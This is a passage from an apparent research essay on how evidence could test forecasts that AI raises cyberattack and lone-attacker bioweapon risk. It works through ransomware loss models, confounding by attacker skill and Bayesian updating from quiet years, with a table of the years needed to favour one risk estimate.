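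Data on software flaws cover far more cases, but they are easy to misread because the share of flaws that attackers exploit can stay the same while the number rises. If AI helps people find 100,000 flaws in a year instead of 50,000, and attackers still exploit 1% of them, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000.

Such a rise would be evidence about attackers' chance of breaking into a network and, less directly, about their ability to write exploits. It wouldn't show how many attackers there are or how much damage they do, because criminals may use one flaw against a single firm and another against thousands. If the new flaws mostly replaced older ones in the same attackers' toolkits, losses might not rise.

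The models predict losses, but worldwide totals are too coarse to test a single scenario. In the small-firm ransomware model, late-2025 AI raises successful attacks from 128 to about 284 a year. If victims paid as often and as much as before, ransom payments would rise by about $25 million. That is 3% of the $813 million Chainalysis counted worldwide for 2024, so an ordinary yearly fluctuation could hide the increase.

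A count of successful attacks on firms of that size would be a much better test. The total alone would be a weak test, because the modellers' own range for the number of groups runs from 1 to 40. But the model also predicts that AI will slightly more than double the count, and incident records from before and after criminals adopted AI could show whether something like that happened. Defenders have adopted AI too, and the model leaves out their response. A flat count would therefore refute its forecast of damage but not its estimate of how much AI helps attackers, because AI could have helped attackers little or helped both sides equally.

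Comparing attackers who use AI with those who don't could also mislead if the two groups differ in skill. In another example from Brown and Cox, which uses invented data, attack B works better than attack A for both elite attackers (91% against 50%) and ordinary ones (10% against 5%). A still has the higher overall success rate (46% against 11%) because elite attackers nearly always choose it. If skilled criminals adopt AI first, their success rate will similarly make it look more useful than it is. To avoid this, investigators would have to compare attackers of similar skill, but they can rarely observe skill.

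### What a year without an attack shows

For biology there are no losses to count, only the absence of an attack. Suppose someone is undecided between a yearly risk of 0.15% and one of 1%, and gives each a 50% probability. A year without an epidemic is almost certain either way, with a probability of 99.85% under the lower figure and 99% under the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the lower figure becomes

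**0.9985 / (0.9985 + 0.99) = 50.2%**

If the lower and higher figures start out equally likely, ten years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would raise the probability of the lower figure to 52%, and a hundred such years would raise it to 70%. One such epidemic would immediately raise the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 87%. It would take about 220 years without one to produce an equally large shift toward the lower figure.

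The next table extends the calculation to other pairs of estimates, assuming that each risk stays constant.

| Event | Lower yearly risk | Higher yearly risk | Quiet years needed to favour the lower risk by ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone-attacker epidemic, baseline and AI scenario | 0.15% | 1% | 269 |
| The same, middle and top of the AI scenario's range | 1.05% | 12.75% | 18 |
| Major worm, baseline and AI that removes all obstacles for lone professionals | 4.2% | 25% | 9 |

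A couple of decades without an attack could therefore rule out the highest estimates for biology but not the central ones. The years without an attack so far are even weaker evidence about the AI scenario, because it applies only once AI has crossed Righetti's capability thresholds and attackers can use it freely. The models of mid-2025 probably had not crossed the laboratory threshold.

Counting failed attempts would test the estimates sooner than counting epidemics, because failed attempts should be much more common. Righetti's inputs imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide in the baseline and 5.2 in the AI scenario. With a complete record of attempts, two or three years of data would usually be enough to favour one rate over the other by ten to one, but it would take about 25 years if only one attempt in ten came to light.

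Righetti expects that government agencies with private information could reduce the uncertainty about willingness more than outside researchers can. But even their records would be incomplete, since US local authorities don't have to report every ideologically motivated plot they stop. A rise in attempts might also have nothing to do with AI. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and Righetti warns that news coverage or a single prominent attack could inspire a similar wave of interest in biological weapons. Investigators would need to know whether the people they caught had used AI and whether it had helped them get further.
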